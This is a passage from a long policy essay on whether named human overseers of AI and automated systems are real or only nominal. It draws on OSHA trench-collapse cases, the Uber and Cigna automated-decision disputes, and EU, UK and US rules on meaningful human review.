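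The AI Act's fines for breaches of Article 26 likewise fall on the deployer, but the Act has no express rule on whether an overseer's knowledge counts as the deployer's. This could matter when an overseer notices a problem and the deployer does nothing. If the overseer's knowledge counts, the deployer's duty to suspend a risky system begins when the overseer has good reason for concern. Otherwise, the deployer could claim that the warning never reached anyone senior. The Commission's guidelines on Article 26 should settle this, preferably by following the American rule and treating the overseer's knowledge as the deployer's.

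A deployer is unlikely to succeed in blaming the software. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada, which had argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that a company cannot excuse harm by calling an AI agent unpredictable, because that unpredictability is a foreseeable risk.

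### The case for personal liability

A company may treat a $5,000 penalty as a cost of doing business, but a person who could be prosecuted has a strong reason to take care. If only the company can be liable, an overseer could sign for checks that never took place, and the company would pay the penalty. Personal liability can also strengthen the overseer's position, because a manager will find it hard to dismiss the objection "I could be prosecuted for this."

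In The Open University's *'Sue me, please'*, Freddie Spindler, a recent law graduate, proposes that every AI-powered service should have a named person, in the customer's own country, who takes legal responsibility for it. A customer with a leaking roof can sue a human builder, who has a name and an address. If a robot did the work, the customer might have to pursue a supplier, a software company and a contractor in different countries.

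Spindler says the idea comes from construction, where someone on site always carries the ultimate legal duty for safety. But in the systems described earlier, the main duties usually fall on companies, and an American competent person does not take over the employer's liability. A named person could still serve as a point of contact who must accept a claim on the company's behalf. But if that person had to pay for a collapsed roof from their own savings, the victim would probably recover very little.

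Blycha and colleagues propose a register linking each AI agent to one or more identified legal persons, which can be companies. This would solve Spindler's problem of finding someone to sue without putting an employee's house at risk. They leave open whether whoever deploys an agent should be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), and warn that strict liability could deter people from using agents unless they can manage and insure the risk.

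Strict liability would be unworkable for an individual overseer. In the benefits office described earlier, seven careful reviewers catch about two-thirds of the 20 wrong decisions made each day. Over 250 working days they would still miss about 1,670, or nearly 240 each. Few people would take a job that made them personally liable for every one of those errors. Those who did could protect themselves by marking doubtful decisions as wrong, which would delay many correct ones.

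Personal liability makes more sense for things the person controls. An overseer deserves to be held liable for falsifying a record or deliberately ignoring a clear danger, but not for missing a plausible error after a proper check. The same principle applies further up the company. Under section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, directors and senior managers can be personally guilty of a company's safety offence if they consented to it, knowingly allowed it or caused it by neglect. A comparable rule for AI would cover the executive who cut the number of reviewers from seven to one, a decision that matters more than anything the remaining reviewer could do in 54 seconds per case.

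### What the retailer can promise

The retailer does not have to wait for legislation. Its letter of engagement to the overseer could include these terms:

- The retailer will not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise you for stopping the software in good faith, even if the stop proves unnecessary.
- Only the board may remove you from the role, and it must give written reasons. You may lose the role for incompetence, dishonesty or a conflict of interest, but not because colleagues resent your decisions.
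- For a year after you leave the role, the board must approve any dismissal or demotion.
- If you ask for more time or staff and a manager refuses, the manager must record the refusal and the reason. You may keep a copy.
- The retailer will pay for your legal defence and any damages you owe for honest mistakes made in the role, as far as the law allows.

The record of refusals helps protect the overseer from both retaliation and blame. If the overseer asked for a second reader in October and the software wrongly rejected hundreds of people in December, the record shows who decided to carry on without one. The retailer would also find it harder to claim that the overseer never raised the problem.

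These promises depend on the retailer's willingness to keep them and the overseer's ability to enforce them. A temporary employee whose contract is about to end gains little from a ban on dismissal, so the retailer should choose someone with a permanent job. At the six-person agency, the owner is the overseer and has no employer who could retaliate, but if the agency is not a limited company, the owner has nobody to share the liability.

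## Why named overseers become a formality on building sites

The retailer's letter of engagement assumes that somebody holds the overseer's role and does the work. American construction companies have had to use competent persons for decades, yet OSHA still finds sites where nobody holds the role or the person who holds it does not know the rules.

### "Whoever is on the job site"

In September 2002 R. Williams Construction, a small contractor, was laying a sewer at a casino project in Santa Ynez, California. According to OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. R. Williams Construction Company*, the trench was 10 to 12 feet deep and no more than four feet wide at the bottom, and water seeped into it constantly. The lowest five feet of the walls were vertical, and the rest sloped at about 45 degrees. In soil this wet, OSHA allows no slope steeper than 34 degrees, so the company relied on shoring. By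 the morning of 19 September, the crew had removed the shoring from one end of the trench to refill that end.

Two labourers, Jose Aguiniga and Adan Palomar, went into the unshored end to clean the pumps, which had been running all night. Cleaning the pumps was their regular job, and they sometimes did it ten times a day. They worked for about 15 minutes, some 25 feet from an excavator. As they were leaving, a wall collapsed. Aguiniga died and Palomar suffered severe injuries.

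The crew gave different accounts afterwards of who had been in charge. J.P. Williams, the owner's younger brother, testified that he was the supervisor and responsible for safety, but one labourer had thought J.P. Williams was another member of the crew. Palomar spoke only Spanish, got his instructions through a colleague and did not know who his supervisor was. Others took orders from Rick Dzamba, the excavator operator, who said J.P. Williams was the boss. The owner, Rodney Williams, said he did not designate a competent person and that the role fell to "whoever is on the job site" and paying attention.

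J.P. Williams and Dzamba had both checked the trench that morning. Dzamba remembered saying that it looked the best it ever had. J.P. Williams had never read OSHA's trenching rules or the company's safety manual, which was behind the seat of his truck, and he had not tested the soil. Dzamba had gone through OSHA's manuals with an earlier employer but had no training as a competent person.

J.P. Williams said he had repeatedly told the crew to stay out of unshored trenches. But the pumps sat in wells that the men could clean only from inside the trench, and the crew could not compact the new soil while there was water at the bottom. Once the shoring was out, Aguiniga and Palomar had to break the rule to do their job. A competent person who knew how the crew worked would have spotted this conflict before the shoring came out.

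#### How the judge inferred incompetence

OSHA charged the company on the ground that either no competent person had inspected the trench or the person who did was not competent. Judge James Barkley upheld the charge in 2004. He accepted that the rules do not specifically require a competent-person course, but J.P. Williams knew nothing about classifying soil or choosing protection.

Barkley judged Dzamba's competence by his conduct. The two labourers had walked past the excavator and worked in front of it, and Barkley did not believe Dzamba's testimony that he never saw them. Barkley concluded that by letting them work in a trench that clearly broke OSHA's rules, Dzamba had shown he was "not capable, for whatever reason" of identifying and correcting hazards.

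Dzamba knew the trench was dangerous, so he may have recognised the hazard and done nothing about it. Under Barkley's approach, the words "for whatever reason" mean that OSHA does not have to prove whether a supervisor was ignorant, careless or reluctant to interrupt the work, which would be difficult. This seems right, since the labourers were in the same danger whatever the explanation.

However, this approach works only after somebody has behaved badly enough for others to notice, and a judge who knows that the wall fell may overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. Other judges have also been less willing to draw such inferences. In the Honey Creek case, OSHA lost a similar argument because it lacked specific evidence, whereas the Barkley case included testimony about what both men knew and did.

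OSHA had proposed penalties of $91,000, including $70,000 for a wilful failure to protect the workers from a cave-in. Barkley found that the company usually did provide protection and had not consciously disregarded the law, so he reduced that violation from wilful to serious. The penalties then totalled $22,000, including $5,000 for the inspection failure. In *Williams Construction Company v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to overturn the decision. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that an employer does not meet its duty by relying on its supervisors' general work experience or "common sense".

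If the role belongs to whoever is paying attention, each person can leave it to the others. Sergio Lopez, the colleague who passed on Palomar's instructions, knew that the two men were going down to the pumps, but neither he nor Dzamba stopped them. A deployer that names "the recruitment team" as the overseer of its hiring software makes the same mistake as Rodney Williams.

### A trained foreman who did not know the rules

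Naming and training someone might not have been enough. On 9 November 2009 a fire department lieutenant in Maumee, Ohio, saw men working in a deep trench in front of the fire station and called OSHA. The inspector found five people in the trench, which was about ten feet deep and had several nearly vertical walls, and asked them to get out. Four of them worked for E.R. Zeiler Excavating, which had between 3 and 15 employees.

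The company had good reason to know the rules from its earlier citations. According to OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. E.R. Zeiler Excavating, Inc*, OSHA had cited it twice in 1981, again in May 2007 for four excavation violations, and again in October 2009 for three more, two weeks before this visit.

James Ridner, the foreman in Maumee, had worked for Zeiler for 22 years and was among the employees it sent on competent-person training in 2007. He testified that he "wasn't fully aware" of what the trench needed. He thought a large water pipe would hold back the north wall, and he had made the hole bigger than necessary because he believed this was safer. He left a ladder in his truck because the crew could get out by climbing onto the pipe and walking up a dirt ramp. By the hearing 11 months later, he had learned the correct slope but still could not explain the rules for cutting a wall into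 steps, the method he had tried on two sides of the trench.

OSHA called the violations wilful and proposed a $56,000 penalty. The first judge saw "a sloppy attitude" at the company but believed Ridner honestly thought the trench was safe, and set the penalty at $8,000. In 2014 OSHRC raised it to $10,000 but agreed with the judge that the violations were serious, not wilful. Zeiler's managers knew the rules from the earlier citations, but Ridner, who dug the trench, did not, and OSHA had not proved that the company disregarded his lack of knowledge.

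OSHA caused some of the gaps in the evidence. It submitted Zeiler's answers to its written questions without the questions, so nobody could tell what the answers meant. It had obtained the company's safety programme but never put it in evidence. Nobody asked Ridner at the hearing whether his course had covered the rules he broke. Commissioner Cynthia Attwood, who described Ridner's ignorance as "remarkable", reluctantly agreed with the result.

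Zeiler could point to the training course after the 2007 citations, and in court the course helped explain why managers had believed Ridner was competent. Neither use required anyone to find out what he had learned. His superintendent had told him to slope or step the walls and left at about noon, before the trench was finished, seeing no reason for concern because Ridner "had done it before". Ridner's lack of knowledge helped the company in court, just as a foreman's confusion at Bolton Fencing helped reduce the penalty there to $5,000.

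### When the fine costs less than the inspection

Revoli Construction, a Massachusetts sewer contractor, had also been warned several times. *Trench Collapse Deaths Ring Out the Old Year* (Confined Space, 2026), by the former OSHA official Jordan Barab, counts at least six OSHA investigations of the company in ten years. In 2023 OSHA proposed a penalty of $16,875 for three violations at an unprotected trench and later reduced it to $5,625. In 2024 it proposed $11,585 because Revoli had no programme of frequent and regular inspections by a competent person, then reduced that to $6,950.

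The hazards behind the 2024 citation were electrical. Workers in Yarmouth, on Cape Cod, had left extension cords with indoor connectors lying on wet ground. On 18 November 2025, a Revoli trench collapsed two-tenths of a mile away and killed Miguel Reis, who was 61.

The US Department of Labor announced on 1 April 2026 that OSHA had cited Revoli for 7 wilful, 33 repeat and 17 serious violations and proposed $4,699,362 in penalties. According to the department, workers were digging out sandy soil and installing steel plates outside the trench when the sand gave way. It alleges that Revoli used a damaged protective system and did not install its shoring as designed. Competent persons are supposed to notice such faults during daily inspections. The earlier citation involved extension cords rather than shoring, so it does not prove that poor inspections caused the collapse, but OSHA had already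 told the company that no competent person was inspecting its sites regularly enough.

The $4.7 million penalty is only a proposal until Revoli pays, settles or loses a challenge. The company had 15 business days to comply, ask for a meeting or contest the citations. *Anatomy of a $4.7M OSHA Citation*, written by the data company FastDOL after the announcement, lists the case as open and notes that Revoli took a 1999 case as far as a ruling by the full Commission.

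Regular inspections would have cost an estimated $12,000 a year if a competent person who costs $60 an hour had spent one hour a day inspecting, 200 days a year. The hourly rate and inspection time are assumptions, not figures from Revoli.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average federal penalty for a serious violation, 2023 | $4,597 |
| Revoli's 2024 penalty after the reduction | $6,950 |
| Revoli's 2024 penalty as first proposed | $11,585 |
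| A year of daily inspections (assumed) | $12,000 |
| Maximum penalty for one serious violation | $16,550 |
| Penalties proposed after the 2025 death | $4,699,362 |

A company that considered only fines would save money by inspecting if the yearly chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeded $12,000. A $6,950 fine would fall short even if OSHA imposed it every year. At the maximum fine for a serious violation, the yearly chance would have to be about 73%. The maximum for a wilful violation is about ten times higher, so a 7% chance would be enough, but wilfulness is hard to prove, as OSHA found with Zeiler. Most employers also see inspectors far less often than Revoli did. Barab calculates that OSHA would need 185 years to visit every workplace once.

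The $12,000 estimate may be too high, because a foreman already on site can inspect at little extra cost, or too low, because finding a hazard leads to further spending. The crew has to wait, and a trench box rents for hundreds to thousands of dollars a day or week, according to Michigan Public (2024). A sensible employer would also consider the risk of a death, insurance premiums and the contracts it might lose. The penalties proposed after Reis died would pay for about 390 years of daily inspections, but a company that thinks a collapse is unlikely may focus more on the fines it has already received.

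Yarmouth, the client, did not wait for OSHA. The local report *Feds fine contractor $4.6 million for role in fatal Yarmouth cave-in accident* says that in January 2026 the town's Select Board voted to require an outside safety consultancy on site at all times. This addresses the problem of overseers who are absent or don't know enough, but it will prevent a collapse only if the consultants can stop the work or someone who can stop it listens to them.

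### Deadlines and absence

Skout Raney, who chairs the safety committee of the National Utility Contractors Association, told Construction Dive that the industry knows how to make trenches safe but doesn't do it consistently. Raney blamed schedule pressure, inadequate supervision and complacency, and said contractors should empower competent persons to stop unsafe work.

Schedule pressure is a plausible cause but hard to prove in a particular case. Zeiler's crew had a specialist on site to connect the new pipe to the old one. The OSHA inspector recalled Ridner saying that the work had to be finished that day because the specialist was there, and that stepping the walls properly would have meant removing a large part of the road. Ridner denied both statements, and the judge did not need to decide who was right. Few supervisors will admit that they left people in danger to save time, so deadlines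 probably matter more than they appear to in the decisions.

Revoli had an unusually visible reason to dislike delays. The company and Yarmouth were already in court when the trench collapsed, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Revoli was claiming more than $1.7 million for late payments and for stoppages the town had ordered, while the town accused Revoli of causing flooding, injuries and other damage. A contractor that believes stoppages have cost it a lot of money may be slow to order one itself, but this does not mean the dispute contributed to the collapse.

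Absence is easier to establish, because someone can usually say when the competent person left. At Stark's Champaign site and on D'Allessandro's job in Boston, the trench changed while that person was away. But being on site is not enough, since both supervisors in the R. Williams case were working on site while the labourers were in the trench.

### Paperwork that satisfies the inspector

A company can have complete safety paperwork and still leave its workers in danger. Occupational Health & Safety's *Questions of Competence* (2003) describes an employer in OSHA's Tampa area that had a safety plan covering trenches, a foreman and a superintendent who had both received competent-person training, and a trench box half a mile from the site. According to Les Groves, OSHA's area director, the employer still let people work in hazardous conditions in a 12-foot trench.

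The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of why organisations respond to laws in this way. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she studied how 346 American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work. The laws did not spell out how employers should comply, and enforcement was weak. Many employers created equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules, which signalled to regulators and the public that they took the law seriously. Edelman called these structures symbolic because, although they could lead to real change, they could also leave managers free to carry on as before.

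Edelman measured when employers created these offices and rules, not whether discrimination fell afterwards. The study explains why a visible role is an attractive response to a vague law, but it doesn't show how often the role is only a formality. In 2011 Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges had become more likely over time to treat an employer's formal structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether those structures worked.

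Judges in construction cases have not gone that far. Barkley looked at what two supervisors did, and the judge in the Bolton case asked what the foreman understood. But Zeiler's certificate carried some weight, because OSHA had to prove that the company knew, or avoided finding out, that its trained foreman was ignorant. The AI Act's "competence, training and authority" is also vague enough that deployers may respond in the way Edelman described. A deployer can easily produce a name and a training record, but an overseer's authority is visible only when the overseer tries to use it.

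In 2018, Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues described a related problem, which they called "safety clutter". The term covers procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. Clutter builds up when two rules require the same check, when a company applies a precaution for dangerous jobs to every job, and when instructions are more detailed than the work needs. It is easier to add a form after an accident than to remove one, because whoever suggests removing it takes a risk. The article explains how clutter accumulates and gives examples, but does not test whether sites with more of it have more accidents.

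Clutter could make a competent person less effective by filling the day with forms, but that fits the British complaints about competence paperwork better than these American cases. R. Williams had too little training and too little clarity about who was responsible, and its one manual was behind a truck seat. Cutting paperwork would not have helped Aguiniga. A deployer should work out which problem it has before it adds or removes a form. Another checklist will make things worse if the overseer already spends the two hours a day completing reports that nobody reads, but putting the overseer's name in writing would help if nobody can say who the overseer is.

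### Whether enforcement changes outcomes

Enforcement can clearly get people out of a trench, as it did when the inspector in Maumee asked the five people in Zeiler's trench to leave. OSHA inspectors also act on what they happen to see. *Safety Fines for Utility Construction Firm* (gHale, 2026) describes how inspectors noticed people in an unprotected trench more than eight feet deep. This led to three repeat citations and just over $380,000 in proposed fines for Always Underground, an Illinois company.

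A penalty may not change what a company does after the inspectors leave. Norris Brothers Excavating received 11 citations at a Tennessee site in 2025, ten of them directly about trench safety, and was contesting them when Donnie Stone died in a trench in December. Sound Construction, in Connecticut, lost a worker in a 12-foot trench in 2023. At a follow-up inspection, OSHA again alleged wilful violations and proposed $1.2 million in penalties. One of the alleged failings was not requiring daily inspections. The follow-up may have prevented a second death there, but the first penalties apparently had not fixed the problem.

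National death counts are the obvious place to look for a wider effect. In 2022, 39 people died in US trenches, the most since 2005, according to Equipment World's *After Alarmingly Deadly Year, Trench Safety Stand Down Set for June 19-23* (2023). OSHA had run a special enforcement programme on trenching since 2018 and stepped it up in mid-2022. Deaths fell to 15 in 2023 and 13 in 2024, according to Equipment World's *12 Trench Collapse Deaths in 2025 So Far* (2025), then rose to 18 in 2025, according to OSHA figures cited in Equipment World's *National Trench Safety Stand Down Set for June 15-19*.

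| Year | Trench deaths | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15 | |
| 2022 | 39 | |
| 2023 | 15 | At least 14 |
| 2024 | 13 | 17 or 18 |
| 2025 | 18 | 17 |
| 2026, to November | At least 8 | |

The 2026 figure of eight deaths is a minimum drawn from separate reports. Headlines on Equipment World's *Safety & Compliance* page report four deaths in California within four months and one in Michigan. The Alaska Department of Labor's *Fatalgram 26 04* describes how two maintenance employees of a medical clinic died in July while replacing a septic tank in an unprotected trench. The eighth death was that of a young worker in Pennsylvania, whose employer faces $254,884 in fines, according to gHale's *Fatal Trench Collapse Brings Safety Fines* (2026). *OSHA Cites Pennsylvania Excavation Contractor After Fatal Trench Collapse* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) lists inspection failures among the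 alleged violations. The true number is probably higher, so the count of eight does not show an improvement on 18.

Enforcement may explain some of the fall in deaths after 2022. But Equipment World's *18 Workers Killed in Trench Collapses Since Record Deadly 2022* puts the number for 2021 at 15, the same as in 2023, and raises the possibility that 2022 was an outlier. If so, deaths would have fallen in 2023 whatever OSHA did. The rise from 13 deaths in 2024 to 18 in 2025 is also weak evidence that enforcement has stopped working. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time.

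The counts are also uncertain. For 2024, Equipment World's *How to Prevent Death by Trench Collapse* gives 17 deaths and Construction Dive, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives 18. On those figures, deaths hardly increased in 2025. Barab's count for 2025 is 17, but his list leaves out a January death in Utah that Equipment World had recorded, which may explain the difference. None of these sources divides deaths by the amount of trenching, and the 2021 infrastructure law has paid for hundreds of additional projects. The same number of deaths across more trenches would mean each trench had become safer.

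Comparing inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones is more informative. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a study of random safety inspections in hazardous Californian industries. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but did not. This is good evidence that inspections prevent injuries. But the study did not isolate the effect of rules about competent persons, so it doesn't show whether inspectors make those people better at their jobs or prevent injuries in some other way, such as by making employers buy equipment.

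Some prosecutors have gone further than fines. According to Equipment World, by October 2026 a contractor and three of its staff faced involuntary manslaughter charges over the death of a 24-year-old in a San Francisco trench. The threat of prison may deter people who treat fines as a business expense, but it will have little effect on a foreman like Ridner, who thought his trench was safe.

### Why enforcement files exaggerate failure

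OSHA's files are a poor guide to how often competent persons fail. Inspectors mostly hear about a site because somebody died, complained or saw the danger from the road. A judge then writes a detailed decision, like those in R. Williams and Zeiler, only if the employer contests the citation. A competent person who gets workers out of a trench before the wall falls will rarely appear in these records.

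Even counts of fatal cases need a comparison with safe sites. Equipment World's *A Deadly Year in the Trenches* found that 21 people died in 2020 and that regulators cited employers in eight cases for not providing a daily inspection. Those citations would be strong evidence for inspections if only one safe site in twenty skipped them, but no evidence if four in ten did. Nobody has published the figure for safe sites, which an agency could obtain by visiting trenches chosen at random.

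The files also leave out failures that have not yet hurt anyone. Before the wall fell, R. Williams had no violations on its record, and nobody outside the company had reason to ask who its competent person was.

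## When human review of automated decisions exists only on paper

Companies that automate decisions about people can also have overseers in name only. Software flags a driver as a fraudster or an insurance claim as unnecessary, an employee approves the result, and the company says that a human decided. An OSHA inspector can look into a trench, but a driver or patient has to rely on the company's account of what the employee did. In a few cases, courts, regulators and journalists have asked for more evidence.

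### Uber's risk team

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, so they could no longer earn money through its app. The messages to three of them gave no details of what they had supposedly done. The drivers took Uber to court in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters, under Article 22 of the GDPR. This article restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can rely on exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent, but must then offer safeguards, including the right to have a human step in.

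Uber replied that humans had made these decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes one such sign, a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud.

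The first court accepted this account in 2021 without testing it. Under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its review (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the review more closely in April 2023. Uber could describe its procedure but offered little evidence that anyone had followed it. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and then decided whether to close the account. The court also noted that Uber had not made clear "what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees" were, as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*. It saw no evidence that anybody had contacted three of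 the drivers or let them give their side. For these three, the court held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", and that the company had breached Article 22.

According to Biber, the court also considered the risk team's location in Kraków. Distance is weak evidence on its own, because someone in Poland can read a trip record as well as someone in London. The lack of contact with drivers matters more, because a driver who cancels five rides over a faulty car may look just like a cheat in the data, and the reviewer can tell the difference only by asking.

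#### The review that the court accepted

The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

An interview is better evidence of human review than a protocol because it can bring out facts that the software lacks. But the driver did not dispute that the interview took place, so the court did not have to find out whether the interviewer understood the software or could have overruled it. Both times a Dutch court accepted Uber's review, it relied on something the drivers had not contested, and people in their position rarely know enough to contest it.

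Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It also pointed out that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. According to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency, the court had ordered Uber to give drivers information about the automated decisions, and in October 2023 Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

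The court ruled the same day that Ola, another ride-hailing company, had to give drivers meaningful information about its use of "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in automated decisions. That case was about access to data, so it adds little on what a reviewer must do.

#### What the accepted review cost the driver

The fourth driver also lost his claim to an explanation because of the interview. The court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš (2023) criticises this narrow reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, because software can be crucial even when a person takes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020, when it granted a request for information even though the decision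 was not fully automated.

On the Dutch reading, a company that convinces a court its reviewers are genuine no longer has to justify automating the decision under Article 22 or explain how the software works. It is therefore important that courts ask for evidence of genuine review.

### A fine for having no reviewer

The Dutch Data Protection Authority went further in August 2026 and fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL, the French regulator, helped with the case. Its announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or removed drivers with low ratings. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

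The regulator found no reviewer, so these findings do not concern one who existed only on paper. Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it would appeal. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

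Still, the decision closes a gap that the 2023 ruling left. A risk team that reviews each permanent closure doesn't help a driver whom the software has already suspended, because the driver stops earning at once. The retailer's one-day hold on rejections avoids this problem. The software vendor Dastra reports that the Dutch regulator takes human intervention to mean real power to overturn the algorithm's decision.

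The fine is about 200 times the penalty that OSHA proposed against Revoli after a death. A company of Uber's size might well spend money on reviewers to avoid another fine. But the incidents date from 2018 to 2022, so some drivers had waited eight years for a decision that could still be overturned on appeal.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna had doctors review denials, and its own records included how long they took. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Cigna's system let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed.

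Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In a statement about a later lawsuit, quoted in The Hospitalist, the company said it used technology to verify the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. Its lawyers told the court that ProPublica's article was "misleading and inflammatory" and that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx worked and when Cigna used it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

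Part of this defence is reasonable. If a plan pays for a test only with certain diagnoses, and the claim lists a different one, a computer can spot the mismatch. A doctor may add little by rereading the codes, so an average of 1.2 seconds would be unsurprising. But if the plan denies the claim on the grounds that the patient did not medically need the test, the codes may not be enough, and the doctor would have to open the file. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what kind of decision the doctors were signing.

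Cigna's doctors also had little time for more demanding cases. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes company dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they could not do these cases well in that time. At four minutes each, Dopke's 60,000 denials would have taken 4,000 hours. The comparison is unfair to Cigna if the PxDx claims really were simple, but even a tenth of that time, 400 hours, is far more than one doctor works in a month.

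#### The lawsuit

In 2023, members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California over its use of an algorithm to deny claims. Their plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the algorithm. In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading. He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan (quoted in Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

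The ruling was only a partial win for the plaintiffs. Drozd let some of them proceed with claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to try again. He also dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so no court has yet ruled on what Cigna's doctors did.

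The case against Cigna is at least a year from trial. By 24 August 2026, when both sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The two sides asked that the remaining plaintiffs have until 29 October to argue that the case should cover everyone in their position. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is pending in Connecticut.

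#### State laws on AI denials

Some states have since passed laws on the doctor's role. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, so denying care without opening the file would not be enough. Arizona has required since July 2026 that an insurer's medical director review such denials individually and use independent medical judgement.

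These laws describe the review more precisely than the AI Act does, because they specify what the reviewer must look at or how to reach a decision. However, neither sets a minimum time per case, and state insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves. An insurer could also argue that matching codes is not a decision about medical necessity, which would reopen the dispute over PxDx.

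### Legal tests for a real reviewer

European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, which Metikoš summarises, require human involvement to be more than symbolic, and the person must be authorised and able to change the decision. This is close to the American definition of a competent person. The Uber ruling shows that a company can fail the European standard by giving the court no evidence of what its reviewers knew or did.

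The standard works less well when the person with the final say works for a different organisation from the one that runs the software. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. In 2018 someone with a negative score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The agency explained only the basics, citing commercial secrecy. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would struggle to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank does not know how the score works.

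Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the EU's Court of Justice on the case in March 2023, proposed closing this gap by treating the credit score itself as the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The loan officer's part may then be a formality, since the score has largely settled the outcome. The court agreed in December 2023 that producing a credit score can be an automated decision.

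The SCHUFA test covers some reviewers whom the ordinary standard might miss. A loan officer with full authority and ten years' experience may still refuse everyone with a low score. A court cannot identify such an officer just by counting how often they follow the score. It has to find out what else the officer looked at, because if the score is right about 95 applicants in 100, a perfect reviewer will follow it 95 times and a reviewer who reads nothing will follow it 100 times.

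The UK put this standard into law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already advised that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a system's recommendation, and that they should weigh it against the other available information rather than apply it routinely.

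Under the AI Act, some systems with a listed use can escape the high-risk class if they do not materially influence decisions. The provider of a CV-sorting tool might claim this exemption by arguing that a recruiter approves every result. Bauer reports that this argument fails under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, open for consultation until 23 June 2026, if the recruiter cannot in practice overturn the output. The final guidelines may differ. The draft is sensible because otherwise a provider could avoid the duty to make oversight possible by pointing to a reviewer who has no power to change the result.

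| Rule | What the reviewer must have or do | If the review is only nominal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and ability to change the decision | The company needs one of the exceptions and must offer safeguards |
| SCHUFA ruling | Decide without drawing strongly on the score | The score itself counts as the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Be meaningfully involved in the decision | The person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result |
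| AI Act, draft guidelines | Be able in fact to overturn the output | The reviewer does not take the system out of the high-risk class |
| California's insurance law | Decide on medical necessity from the patient's circumstances | The insurer breaks the law by denying the care |

### Approving decisions and overseeing a system

A company can satisfy one of these rules and still break another. Baum and Laux (2026) explain why in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* by distinguishing two roles a person can have. A person is a gate if the system needs their approval before a decision takes effect, and a switch if they can step in but the system carries on when they do nothing.

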